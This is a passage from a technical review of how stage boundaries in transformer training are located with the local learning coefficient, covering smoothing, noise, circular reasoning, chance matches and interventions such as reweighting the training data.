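Peaks and troughs are usually safer, but a close pair of them can disappear. In LM3, the LLC falls by only 1.57 between a peak and a trough that are 0.27 apart in log time. Suppose the slope is a parabola that crosses zero at both ends of the stage. Additional Gaussian smoothing would then have these effects:

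| Extra smoothing width in log time | Approximate width in steps | Peak | Trough | Fall in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,500 | 8,500 | 1.57 |
| 0.05 | 370 | 6,560 | 8,420 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 740 | 6,800 | 8,130 | 0.46 |
| 0.134 or more | 1,000 or more | none | none | none |

As the smoothing increases, the two boundaries move closer and then disappear together. A smoothing width of 1,000 steps, or 2% of a 50,000-step run, is enough to remove LM3. These numbers are only a guide, because the Gaussian process that Hoogland and colleagues fit to the LLC estimates is not exactly this kind of average, and the published curve already includes some smoothing. They suggest that LM3 could be detectable only with light smoothing, which is how the team describes its own.

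### Sampling noise and the late curve

With too little smoothing, noise in the estimates creates false boundaries. In a test on the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that reusing the sampler's random seed hid some of this noise, mainly toward the end of training.

Suppose each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 4.2, the average that the team found across repeated estimates. If the errors are independent, the difference between two neighboring estimates has a standard deviation of 5.9. If resetting the seed gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.9, but that of each estimate's error stays at 4.2.

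The correlation probably weakens as the model changes, so estimates far apart in training can still have quite different errors. These errors could add a slow, smooth wave to the LLC curve that looks like a real rise or fall. More smoothing would not reveal this. A better check is to calculate the whole curve several times, with one sampler seed per curve, and compare the boundaries.

Even with smoothing, the slope against log time remains noisy late in training. The language model has about 80 checkpoints within 0.1 in log time of step 40,000. If their LLC estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, the slope of a straight line fitted to them has a standard error of about 1.9, while the average slope during LM5 is only 1.6. The measured slope could therefore cross zero several times by chance while the LLC rises slowly.

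This may explain why LM5 is hard to divide consistently. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five seeds and found LM1 to LM4 in every run, but LM5 split into additional stages in three of them. The splits could still reflect real differences between the runs.

### Scanning first and saving later

A researcher usually has to choose a checkpoint schedule before knowing where the interesting changes will be. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) avoids this by training each model twice. The models are one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 97 over 30,000 steps.

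Truong first trained each model without saving checkpoints, recording the loss, accuracy, overall weight size and a hash of the parameters (a short code that changes if any parameter changes) every 100 steps. Truong then selected steps by a fixed rule and retrained each model from the same seed, saving only the selected steps. At each one, the program compared the hash, training loss and weight size with those from the first run, and stopped if they did not match. Across the 20 runs in the main experiment, Truong kept checkpoints for 145 of about 6,000 recorded steps.

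The second run has to repeat the first exactly. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences that can grow during training. Truong required deterministic versions of these calculations and tested them by continuing training twice from each of three checkpoints and checking that the parameters, optimizer state and raw outputs matched bit for bit. Equal accuracy would not have been enough, because different models can have the same accuracy.

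A stage boundary defined by a threshold is ambiguous if a run can cross the threshold more than once, unless the definition specifies which crossing counts. Truong faced this problem when choosing checkpoints to compare how models respond when training is perturbed, though not to locate stage boundaries. Truong wanted checkpoints from before a model first reached 95 percent test accuracy. Some runs later fell back below that level, so a rule based on current accuracy would also have included late checkpoints. Using the first crossing changed the classification of 47 scanned points.

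To find stage boundaries this way, we would scan the run for candidates, then retrain it and save many checkpoints around each one. Loss and weight size take little compute to measure but may not reveal a pause in the LLC, so the first pass should include some LLC estimates. For the language model, one estimate takes about 0.4 GPU hours and retraining takes 6. A first pass with 50 estimates, a second training run and 100 more estimates around the candidates would take about 66 GPU hours, compared with 200 for the full curve. The first pass could still miss a stage as short as LM3.

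Repeating a large model's full training run may cost too much. If the developers kept the optimizer state and data order, they could restart from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeat only the training around a candidate boundary. They would need to compare the end of the repeated section with the next checkpoint from the original run, because if the two runs diverge, the repeat no longer shows where the original boundary was.

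### Testing the settings and reporting an interval

We can test whether a boundary depends on checkpoint spacing by deleting checkpoints, which requires no new training or sampling. We drop every second estimate, repeat the smoothing and slope calculation on those that remain, and then do the same using only the dropped estimates. If the boundary moves by about the new spacing, the number of checkpoints is the main limit on how precisely we can locate it. If the boundary disappears, it depended on the original checkpoint density. When the estimates share a sampler seed, the two halves have similar errors, so we learn little about sampling noise from their agreement.

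A sweep of smoothing widths and tolerances tests the other settings. For the shoulder with *a* = 0.5, four smoothing widths and three tolerances give these results, with each cell recording whether the shoulder counts as a boundary in log time:

| Smoothing width (*s*) | Lowest slope | Tolerance 0.52 | Tolerance 0.6 | Tolerance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | no | yes | yes |
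| 0.3 | 0.59 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | no | no | yes |

The shoulder counts as a boundary in 8 of the 12 combinations, while an isolated peak would normally count in all 12. The sweep helps us find which settings a boundary depends on, but 8 out of 12 does not mean a 67 percent probability that the boundary is real, because adding looser tolerances to the table would raise the share.

We can then report an interval instead of a single step. For this shoulder, it would run from step 6,500 to about 9,900 if we include both time axes and all four smoothing widths. For the end of LR3, the neighboring checkpoints give an interval of roughly 121,000 to 131,000, before we allow for sampling noise or the choice of axis.

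An interval can also describe a change that takes thousands of steps. More checkpoints would show more precisely when the change starts and ends but would not shorten it, so a paper should specify which kind of interval it reports.

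## Circular reasoning and chance agreement

An interval shows how precisely we can place a boundary, but not whether anything happened there. To check that, researchers usually look for other measurements that change at about the same step. This agreement is weaker evidence if the boundary influenced which measurements they chose, and some agreement will happen by chance.

### How circularity enters

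Circular reasoning most often arises when researchers find the boundaries first and then search for changes that match them, as Hoogland and colleagues did. In the 2024 version of their paper, they point out that the right probe can make a stage easy to isolate, but that researchers must already know the stage exists, and something about it, to choose that probe. They make this point in favor of the LLC, but it also makes the probes weaker confirmation of the stages.

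Each probe curve has several features that could match a stage boundary, so there are more possible matches than probes. The team uses the minimum of the bigram score, the step at which removing the positional embedding begins to increase the loss, and the start of the rise in the prefix-matching score. They match other changes only to a whole stage, which is much easier because any change has to fall within some stage. The LM2 stage alone covers almost a third of the logarithmic axis between steps 100 and 50,000.

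Reasoning can also become circular when researchers adjust the smoothing or tolerance until the boundaries look sensible. The closest example is the 2024 analysis of the regression model, in which the team loosened the tolerance and then used forms, curvature and probes to support the four added boundaries. They disclosed this, and nothing suggests that they chose the main tolerance to fit the probes, but they do not explain how they chose it. More boundaries also make matches easier to find. By the method in the next subsection, the chance that a random event falls within 25 percent of a boundary rises from 24 percent with four boundaries to 46 percent with eight.

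Names can also make an argument circular. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues summarize LM1 as the stage in which the model learns common bigrams. They use this only as a label, but it comes from the bigram score, so citing that score as proof that LM1 is "the bigram stage" would repeat the observation behind the name.

Labels can also be broader than the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues describe LM2 as the stage for common "multigrams", which include patterns with gaps between tokens. The *n*-gram probe tested only unbroken sequences, and the 2024 version of the original study left open whether the model also learned patterns with gaps. Theoretical labels such as "phase transition" need similar care. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a warning from Bahri and co-authors that the term is a metaphor in deep learning,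 because training is far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

Finally, researchers may treat two measures as independent when both come from the same source. The test loss, bigram score, *n*-gram score and in-context learning score all depend on the model's predicted probabilities, so one change in the predictions can change all four. The path through function space is also computed from the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues note that when the loss is the squared error, it is also a squared distance in function space between the model's outputs and the correct answers. A turn in the path and a change in the loss may therefore reflect the same change in the outputs.

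The LLC estimate also depends partly on the loss, because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the average sampled loss. If the checkpoint's loss briefly rose by 0.05 and the average sampled loss did not change, the language model's estimate would fall by 21.7 × 0.05, or about 1.1, which is more than two thirds of the fall in LM3.

### How often chance produces a match

Hoogland and colleagues do not estimate how many matches to expect by chance, so the calculations here are our own. Suppose a probe has one notable event, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in log time between steps 100 and 50,000. This range has length log(50,000/100) = 6.21. An event is within 25 percent of a boundary if it falls between 0.75 and 1.25 times the boundary's step, a window of length log(1.25/0.75) = 0.51.

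The language model has four internal boundaries, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Their windows add up to 2.04, but the middle two overlap by 0.24, so the four windows together cover 1.80. The chance of a match is 1.80/6.21, or 29 percent. The table gives the same calculation for a narrower window and for the regression model, whose range runs from step 100 to step 500,000. The last two columns assume ten unrelated probes.

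| Model | Match window | Chance for one event | Expected matches in ten | Matches needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 25% | 29% | 2.9 | 6 |
| Language | 10% | 13% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Regression | 25% | 24% | 2.4 | 6 |
| Regression | 10% | 9% | 0.9 | 4 |

Ten unrelated probes would therefore give about three loose matches to the language model's boundaries. The chance of at least one is 97 percent, so a paper that tested ten such probes and reported only the best match would almost always have a match to report.

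These figures depend on the assumptions. The language model's 29 percent falls to 21 percent if its range starts at step 10 and rises to 39 percent if the range starts at step 500. Making events equally likely in linear time hardly changes the language model's figures, but it doubles the regression model's chance of a loose match to 49 percent, because the windows around its late boundaries cover so many steps.

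Flexible matching has a larger effect. If each probe has three features that could count as a match, such as the start, middle and end of a rise, and their positions are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one falls within 25 percent of a language model boundary.

A high count is also more likely to occur by chance when the probes are related. With ten independent probes, six or more loose matches would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If the probes instead form groups of four, three and three, and all the probes in a group change at the same step, matches in any two groups give at least six in total, and the chance rises to about 20 percent.

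The strength of the bigram evidence depends on how many probes the team tried. The bigram score reaches its minimum around step 900, and the analyzed checkpoints are 100 steps apart. If we count anything from step 800 to step 1,000 as a match to this boundary, a randomly timed event would match 3.6 percent of the time. The match would be good evidence if the team had chosen the bigram score in advance as their only probe. If it was the best of ten unrelated probes, the chance that at least one would match this boundary is 31 percent. The actual situation is probably between these two cases, since earlier work on transformers had already made bigrams an obvious thing to test.

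### The Hessian comparison

The two versions of the study by Hoogland and colleagues also differ in what they count as a match. To show what the LLC adds, the team compared it with curvature measures from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the Hessian's principal directions. For the regression model, the team tracked the largest eigenvalues and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

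They expect these measures to miss degeneracy because the steepest directions dominate them. Suppose that at a minimum, the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others. The trace is 1,100 and the LLC is 101/2 = 50.5. If 50 of the shallow directions stop affecting the loss, the LLC falls by about half, to 25.5. The trace falls by less than 5 percent, to 1,050, and the largest eigenvalue does not change.

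Counting the nonzero eigenvalues would detect this change but could not distinguish an unused parameter from one whose effect on the loss is *w*⁴, since both have zero curvature at the minimum.

The curvature turns at around steps 20,000 and 120,000. The 2024 version counts this as missing two of the four main boundaries and the 2025 version as missing three, but neither lists the boundaries it counted as detected. The turn at 120,000 is within 5 percent of the boundary at 126,000. The turn at 20,000 is at half the step number of the boundary at 40,000. A window wide enough to accept it would also accept about half of all random events, so the 2025 count is more reasonable. Without a fixed window, the same curves can support either count.

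The comparison is also circular, and a fixed window would not solve this. The LLC defines the boundaries, so it cannot miss any, while the Hessian measures have to match boundaries from another method. If we used turning points in curvature as the reference, the LLC would miss the one at step 20,000, because the LLC is still rising there. The experiment shows that the two measures behave differently, but we need outside evidence to decide which boundaries matter more.

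The 2024 version also treats the Hessian as a weaker alternative measure when it misses main boundaries, but as supporting evidence when it turns near a proposed substage. A measure can reasonably be informative about only some changes, but readers should know in advance which changes it will help to judge.

### What the method has in its favor

The LLC estimator does not refer to bigrams, attention heads or in-context learning. The procedure is automatic once the settings are chosen, so knowledge of those structures can bias the boundaries only through that choice. The risk of circularity is therefore mostly in the probes, and anyone can reduce it by applying the published settings to a new training run.

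The order of the changes can also be predicted without an LLC curve, because the probes measure linked mechanisms. Induction heads, for example, depend on previous-token heads.

Earlier work gives another reason to expect this order. Hoogland and colleagues note that Olsson and co-authors found a similar progression in fully trained models of increasing depth. Models with no attention layers learn bigrams, those with one layer learn three-token patterns with gaps, and those with two layers form induction heads. The language model goes through a similar sequence within one training run. Three events in random order would match such a prediction one time in six, so the match is modest support for the sequence of stages, but not for the steps at which they begin and end. Because the stages are linked in this way, we should not count the probes as independent evidence.

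The team also reports finding no significant change in LM5 or LR5, although leaving those stages out would have made the agreement look better. Their claims became more cautious between versions. In the 2024 version they aim to validate the stages as "genuine", whereas in the 2025 version they describe the link between degeneracy and development as "suggestive evidence" and call for work that could establish a causal connection.

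### Committing in advance and dating blind

The simplest remedy is to write down the rules before computing the results. For a boundary study, these would include the smoothing, the time axis, the tolerance, the list of probes, the feature used to date each probe, and the match window. Researchers rarely know good settings at the start, so they could choose them on pilot runs and then apply them unchanged to new runs.

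The closest published example is Truong's study, which compares checkpoints but does not date stage boundaries. Truong developed the analysis on five pairs of runs, froze the main rules and then trained ten new pairs. The main question was whether checkpoints differ reliably in how they respond when weight decay triples for 200 steps. On the new runs, 93 percent of the relevant variance came from differences between checkpoints and the rest from noise between repetitions. Truong reserves the word "preregistered" for choices made before seeing any data, and calls the final procedure "development-informed". The same distinction would be useful in boundary studies.

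Blinding prevents the boundaries from influencing how researchers read the probes. Truong's program calculated 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and optimizer without access to the responses the measurements were meant to predict. Similarly, one person or program could record when each probe changes without seeing the LLC curve, and another could find the stage boundaries without seeing the probes. This works best on new runs, because anyone who has read the original study already knows to look near steps 900 and 8,500.

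Researchers should also publish when each probe they tried changed during training, including probes that matched no boundary. Hoogland and colleagues do some of this for the regression model, reporting changes that fall inside stages. A complete list would let readers calculate the match rate for any window.

That match rate still needs a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing interpretability findings against random versions of a network, for example with new random weights or shuffled labels. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs.) Researchers apply their method to *B* random versions and count the number *k* that score at least as well as the real network. The *p*-value is

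(*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level when the null hypothesis is true.

Truong's study shows why the random version needs careful design. When Truong used the 15 measurements to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike, the matches were 16.1 percent better than those based on the loss and weight size alone. Truong then made placebo measurements by keeping the part of each measurement that the loss and weight size could predict and shuffling the rest between runs. The median placebo improved the matches by 12.9 percent, and 30 of 100 placebos did at least as well as the real measurements (*p* = 0.31).

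Truong also added an artificial signal to check whether the test could detect a real effect. The test detected the artificial signal only when it was about eight times as strong as the signal in the real measurements, so a weak effect remains possible.

Shuffling probe curves between seeds is less suitable for boundaries because it changes very little if every seed reaches a stage at about the same step. It is better to shift all the boundaries by the same amount in log time, moving any that pass the end of the run back to the start, and count the matches again. This preserves the spacing of the boundaries and the relationships between probes.

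We can try this on the trajectory PCA forms, for which Hoogland and colleagues published the steps. In the language model, both forms are within 10 percent of a boundary, and only 2.7 percent of all possible shifts do as well. With a 25 percent window, 8.2 percent do. In the regression model, two of the four forms are within 25 percent of a boundary, and 27 percent of shifts do at least as well. The forms therefore give some support to the language model's boundaries and almost none to the regression model's. We chose these windows after seeing the data, and the change from 2.7 to 8.2 percent shows how much that choice can matter.

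Shifting tests whether the dates agree, but not what caused the pauses. To test the cause, researchers could train a control model on text with its tokens in random order, which would preserve token frequencies but remove information about which token tends to follow which. If the control model's LLC curve also paused near step 900, learning token pairs could not explain that pause.

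## Checks that do not depend on the original curve

Several checks need new training runs. Researchers can train a control model on shuffled text, repeat the run with other seeds, remove a layer, or change how quickly a particular structure forms. The last of these is the strongest test because it can show what a boundary depends on. Several teams have done this, but none reports how an LLC boundary responded.

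### New seeds

Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five runs of the language model and LR1 to LR5 in all five runs of the regression model. Only LM5 varied, splitting into further stages in three runs.

These results make it unlikely that the main stages come from one lucky initialization, but five runs are too few to rule out that a stage is missing from almost half of all runs. A stage that occurs in only 55 percent of runs would still appear in all five about 5 percent of the time. For the splitting of LM5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent, which is too wide to be of much use. Wang and colleagues' failure to find LM3 in some other seeds is therefore compatible with the five successes here, and their different sampler settings may also have contributed.

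Runs of the same model with different seeds still share a data source, architecture, optimizer and LLC estimator, so any effects these create will recur. In every regression run, for example, the learning rate peaks at step 250,000 and then falls. If the falling rate caused the trough in the LLC at step 320,000, we would see that trough in all five seeds. Moving the learning rate peak to step 150,000 would test this, because a boundary that depends on the schedule should also move earlier. The language model had a constant learning rate, so changes in the rate can't explain its boundaries.

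Replication is more informative when researchers also vary things that should not matter, such as the sampler's localization strength or the text it uses. Publishing the boundary steps for each seed would also help. Hoogland and colleagues report which stages recurred but not their boundary steps, so we cannot compare the spread between seeds with the checkpoint spacing.

### A model with one layer

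The one-layer language model had the same training data and vocabulary as the two-layer model, but it cannot form the usual two-layer induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues still found the same changes in its bigram score and use of positional embeddings at step 900, along with a sudden improvement in the scores for common sequences.

This rules out any explanation of these changes that requires a second layer, including the first connections of the induction circuit. The timing more likely comes from the data and the optimizer, which the two models share.

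The LLC curves agree less well, because step 900 is the one-layer model's second boundary and follows a fall in the LLC. The team reports no matching change for the extra boundary near step 400. They do note that the LLC falls just before a bump in the loss curve, as it does in LM3 in the two-layer model.

The one-layer model's stronger localization (300 instead of 100) could account for some of the difference. Suppose the steepness *c* of one direction drops from 23 to 6.9 while the true LLC stays the same. By the formula in the section on the LLC curve, that direction's contribution falls by 18 percent with the two-layer settings and by 35 percent with the one-layer settings. The same flattening could therefore slow the rise of the two-layer curve but make the one-layer curve fall. Estimating the LLC of both models with the same settings would show how much this matters.

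The one-layer model could also serve as a negative control for LM4. If the boundary at step 17,000 marks the completion of the induction circuit, a model that cannot form the circuit should not have a matching boundary. The team's comparison covers only early development, so it does not show whether the one-layer model has one.

### Changing the architecture or holding parts fixed

An intervention allows more specific predictions. If the pause at step 17,000 marks the end of the induction circuit's formation, it should come earlier when the circuit forms earlier and disappear when the circuit cannot form. The pause at step 900 should stay at the same step, because the circuit has not formed by then.

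Olsson and colleagues tried an early version of this by changing the architecture. Instead of relying on previous-token heads to record which token came before each position, they built this information into the keys, the vectors that a head compares with the current position when it decides where to attend. The new key at position *j* was

σ(α) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

where *k*ⱼ is the ordinary key, α is a number that each head learns, and σ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. In larger models, the improvement came earlier than usual.

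This is good evidence that the timing of the jump depends on when a head can get information about the previous token. It is less useful for locating LLC boundaries, which the team did not measure. The new architecture also has a different loss landscape, so its LLC curve could change for reasons unrelated to the induction circuit.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies the parts of the circuit separately. The researchers trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a synthetic in-context learning task and used a method they call clamping, which modifies chosen activations throughout training while gradients still flow through the network. Most earlier causal work intervened on finished networks or on checkpoints from normal training, which can show what a part does but not how it affects the formation of other parts.

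Parts of the circuit formed sooner than usual when the researchers isolated them, so some of the normal delay probably occurs because the parts depend on one another. A single boundary for the whole circuit could hide several start times.

The researchers also suggest that a larger vocabulary makes copying harder and so delays induction heads. If so, training the language model with GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, instead of 5,000, should make LM4 end later. It should also weaken the pause at the end of LM1, since Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary made that pause prominent. Few alternative explanations would predict both effects, and nobody seems to have tested for them.

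### Suppressing syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar experiment on grammar in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern called syntactic attention structure. This structure appeared abruptly as the loss dropped, and grammatical ability improved at a second break later in training. Both breaks remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them.

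Syntactic attention appeared before grammatical ability, but this order alone does not show that one caused the other. Training with an added loss term that discouraged syntactic attention showed that the models needed it to develop grammatical ability. Suppressing it for only a short part of training improved the final model, which suggests that it competes with other useful strategies.

This study also tracked model complexity, using measures other than the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues note that Fisher information and the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings both spiked when the structure appeared. Fisher information reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the embeddings effectively vary in. Comparing LLC curves from normal and suppressed runs would show whether removing the structure also removes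 a boundary.

### Reweighting the training data

The closest existing experiment to a direct test is in *Patterning*, which retrained the two-layer language model on reweighted data. The researchers did this in four steps:

1. They measured how each of the 16 attention heads responds when one token gets slightly more weight in the training data. They call these responses susceptibilities.
2. They applied PCA to the responses. Tokens that complete a repeated pair had strongly negative scores on the second component.
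3. They multiplied each token's training loss by a weight. Tokens scoring below −2 got the full new weight, those above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight.
4. They trained four seeds with each of four weightings and tracked the induction heads and previous-token heads.

The last column of the table gives the second component's share of the variance in the first seed. The researchers use this share as a rough sign of how clearly the model separates repeated pairs from other tokens.

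| Weight on repeated pairs | Induction heads | Second component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost entirely absent | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than baseline | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The attention scores changed as predicted, which is strong evidence that repeated pairs in the data control when the circuit forms. The last column is a less reliable measure of the circuit's strength, since its value is lower at a weight of 4 than at the baseline.

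The loss curves support the same conclusion. At weights of 0 and 2, they separated from the baseline at about the time the circuit normally forms. At a weight of 4, they separated sooner, perhaps because the circuit formed earlier or the reweighting was more extreme.

The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because a weight of 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The runs lasted only about 20,000 steps, so it is unclear whether a weight of 0 blocked the circuit or only delayed it greatly.

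The choice of tokens depended on the same kind of local sampling as the LLC estimate, but the result is not circular because the researchers measured the outcome from attention patterns in newly trained models.

They do not report LLC curves for these models. Such curves would let us compare three explanations of the boundary at step 17,000:

| Explanation of the pause at 17,000 | Repeated pairs get a weight of 4 | Repeated pairs get a weight of 0 |
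|---|---|---|
| It marks the end of the circuit's formation | comes earlier; pause at 900 stays | disappears; pause at 900 stays |
| It depends on the overall pace of learning | both pauses come earlier | both pauses come later |
| It comes from something the runs share, such as the sampler | neither moves | neither moves |

The retrained models repeated a fixed set of data that would normally last about 4,000 steps, so the right comparison is with the baseline runs, not the original model. The sampler should also use the original, unweighted data for every model, because reweighting the data changes the loss function and could change the LLC even if the parameters were identical.

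The test would take little compute if the checkpoints still exist. Each curve for the original study's additional seeds took about 2 TPU hours, and at that rate all 16 curves would take at most 32 TPU hours. Measuring the susceptibilities for the reweighting took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once.

### Reweighting at different times

A more precise intervention changes the data only during part of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict when this should matter most. They measure the influence of one example on another by sampling parameters near a checkpoint and calculating

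−Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that training more on the first example should help with the second.

Suppose that a share π of the sampled parameters belongs to one solution and the rest to another. The covariance then includes the extra term

π(1 − π) · *d*₁ · *d*₂

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the two solutions' average losses on each example. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the solutions have equal shares, but only 0.09 when one has 90 percent. Influence can therefore peak halfway through a switch, especially for examples on which the solutions disagree most.

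Hoogland and colleagues put their boundaries at the pauses in the LLC curve. If the stages are the long climbs, this peak should fall in the middle of a stage. A peak in influence near step 17,000 would only weakly support the boundary there. A peak during LM4, with low values on either side, would fit better.

Lee and colleagues tested their prediction on a linear network that learns the features of eight objects. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" initially helps it learn "sparrow", since both are animals, but later hurts when it has to separate mammals from birds. The team retrained the network without "dog" and found a similar pattern in the losses. The match in their main plot is close partly because they chose the sampler settings that agreed best with the retraining. But they also derived the influence curve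 mathematically, and it had the same general pattern.

They then removed individual examples only during short windows of training. The loss changed most when the window covered the example's peak influence. This is stronger evidence than the match between curves because it tests the predicted timing by changing training at that time.

In a small language model, the team gave extra weight to repeated pairs either before the induction circuit began to form or as it began to form. The later weighting sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more. This narrows down when the data matters, but the team again measured the formation of induction heads, not the position of an LLC boundary.

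### Two-peaked outcomes and hysteresis

Catastrophe theory, which grew out of René Thom's work, gives other criteria for a genuine transition. It studies systems whose resting state can jump when outside conditions change smoothly. In the standard example, the state *x* settles at a minimum of

*x*⁴/4 − *ax*²/2 − *bx*

If *a* is zero or negative, there is only one minimum, and *x* changes smoothly as we vary *b*. If *a* is 3, there are two minima whenever *b* is between −2 and 2. The state then depends on where *b* started:

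| *b* | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* as *b* rises | −2.10 | −1.88 | −1.73 | −1.53 | 2.10 |
| *x* as *b* falls | −2.10 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 2.10 |

*x* jumps at *b* = 2 when *b* is rising and at *b* = −2 when *b* is falling. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Between these two values, systems with the same *a* and *b* can be in either state, so outcomes across many such systems should have two peaks with few cases in the middle.

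In 1996, Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar applied criteria of this kind to small networks that learned to solve balance-scale problems, a standard task in research on child development. They found no evidence of stage transitions. Hoogland and colleagues cite the paper to show that the idea of stages in neural networks is decades old, but they do not apply its criteria to their own models.

Two-peaked outcomes occur in some networks. *Patterning* includes experiments on transformers that decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. Two rules fit all the training examples. One checks the nesting, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The researchers trained 100 models, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data, and tested them on strings that separate the rules. Most models had learned to count and some to check nesting,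 and the distribution of accuracy across models had two peaks on these strings.

Adding more strings that were nearly nested removed one peak, and all 100 retrained models learned to count. This resembles moving *b* out of the range with two minima. Hu and colleagues saw a related split between a fast and a slow route when they destabilized an image classifier. Five language runs are too few to look for two peaks in LM5.

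Two peaks in the distribution of scores across seeds at a single training step are weaker evidence of a jump. Suppose a score takes 1,000 steps to rise smoothly, and different seeds start this rise at times spread evenly over 10,000 steps. Halfway through that period, about 10 percent of the runs are partway through their rise. The rest have either low or high scores, so the distribution has two peaks even though no run jumped. Comparing final outcomes, as in the parentheses experiment, or lining up the runs by when the rise begins is safer.

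Hysteresis would be more convincing, but we cannot run training backward to test for it. We could instead slowly increase the weight on repeated pairs from 0 until induction heads form, then decrease it until they disappear. If they form at a weight of 0.8 and survive down to 0.2, their presence depends on the model's history.

A slow response can look like hysteresis, because a network's parameters need time to adjust. To tell them apart, we would repeat the experiment with longer waits at each weight. The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 should shrink if it comes from slow adjustment, but true hysteresis would leave a gap however long we waited. *Patterning* raises the related possibility, which it does not test, that after a temporary change to the data has pushed a model far enough toward a structure, the original data may be enough to finish it.

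### Whether degeneracy drives development

Even if an LLC boundary moved with the induction circuit, we would not know that degeneracy caused the circuit to form. The circuit could change the LLC, or the data could affect both. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. The title of their 2025 preprint, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, makes a causal claim, but the journal version replaces "Drives" with "and".

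The parentheses experiment comes closer to this question because *Patterning* reports how each change to the data affected the LLC in 15 trained models. The nearly nested strings raised the LLC substantially in models that check nesting but hardly at all in models that count. Retraining then favored counting, as the theory predicts.

In a second change, the researchers added strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which they expected to raise the LLC of the counting models. The LLC instead fell in both kinds of model, but it fell further in those that check nesting. Average accuracy on the test strings rose from 0.31 to 0.50, so more models learned to check nesting. This still fits the theory because the difference between the two LLCs moved in the intended direction, though for an unexpected reason.

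Neither result isolates the effect of the LLC. New examples also change the gradients at every training step, which could favor one rule even if degeneracy plays no role. The measurements also cover only finished models, so they do not show how a boundary forms during training.

A better test would change degeneracy while keeping the data fixed. One could try this with the regression model, because the collapse of its layer normalization weights may explain part of the LLC's fall in LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues list collapsed embeddings and attention patterns as other possible causes.

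We could retrain the regression model on the same data while holding its normalization weights at their starting values. Other weights might collapse instead, so we would have to check that the LLC no longer fell. If the LLC did not fall but the model still became worse at handling unusually large inputs between steps 75,000 and 130,000, the change in behavior would not depend on the rise in degeneracy.
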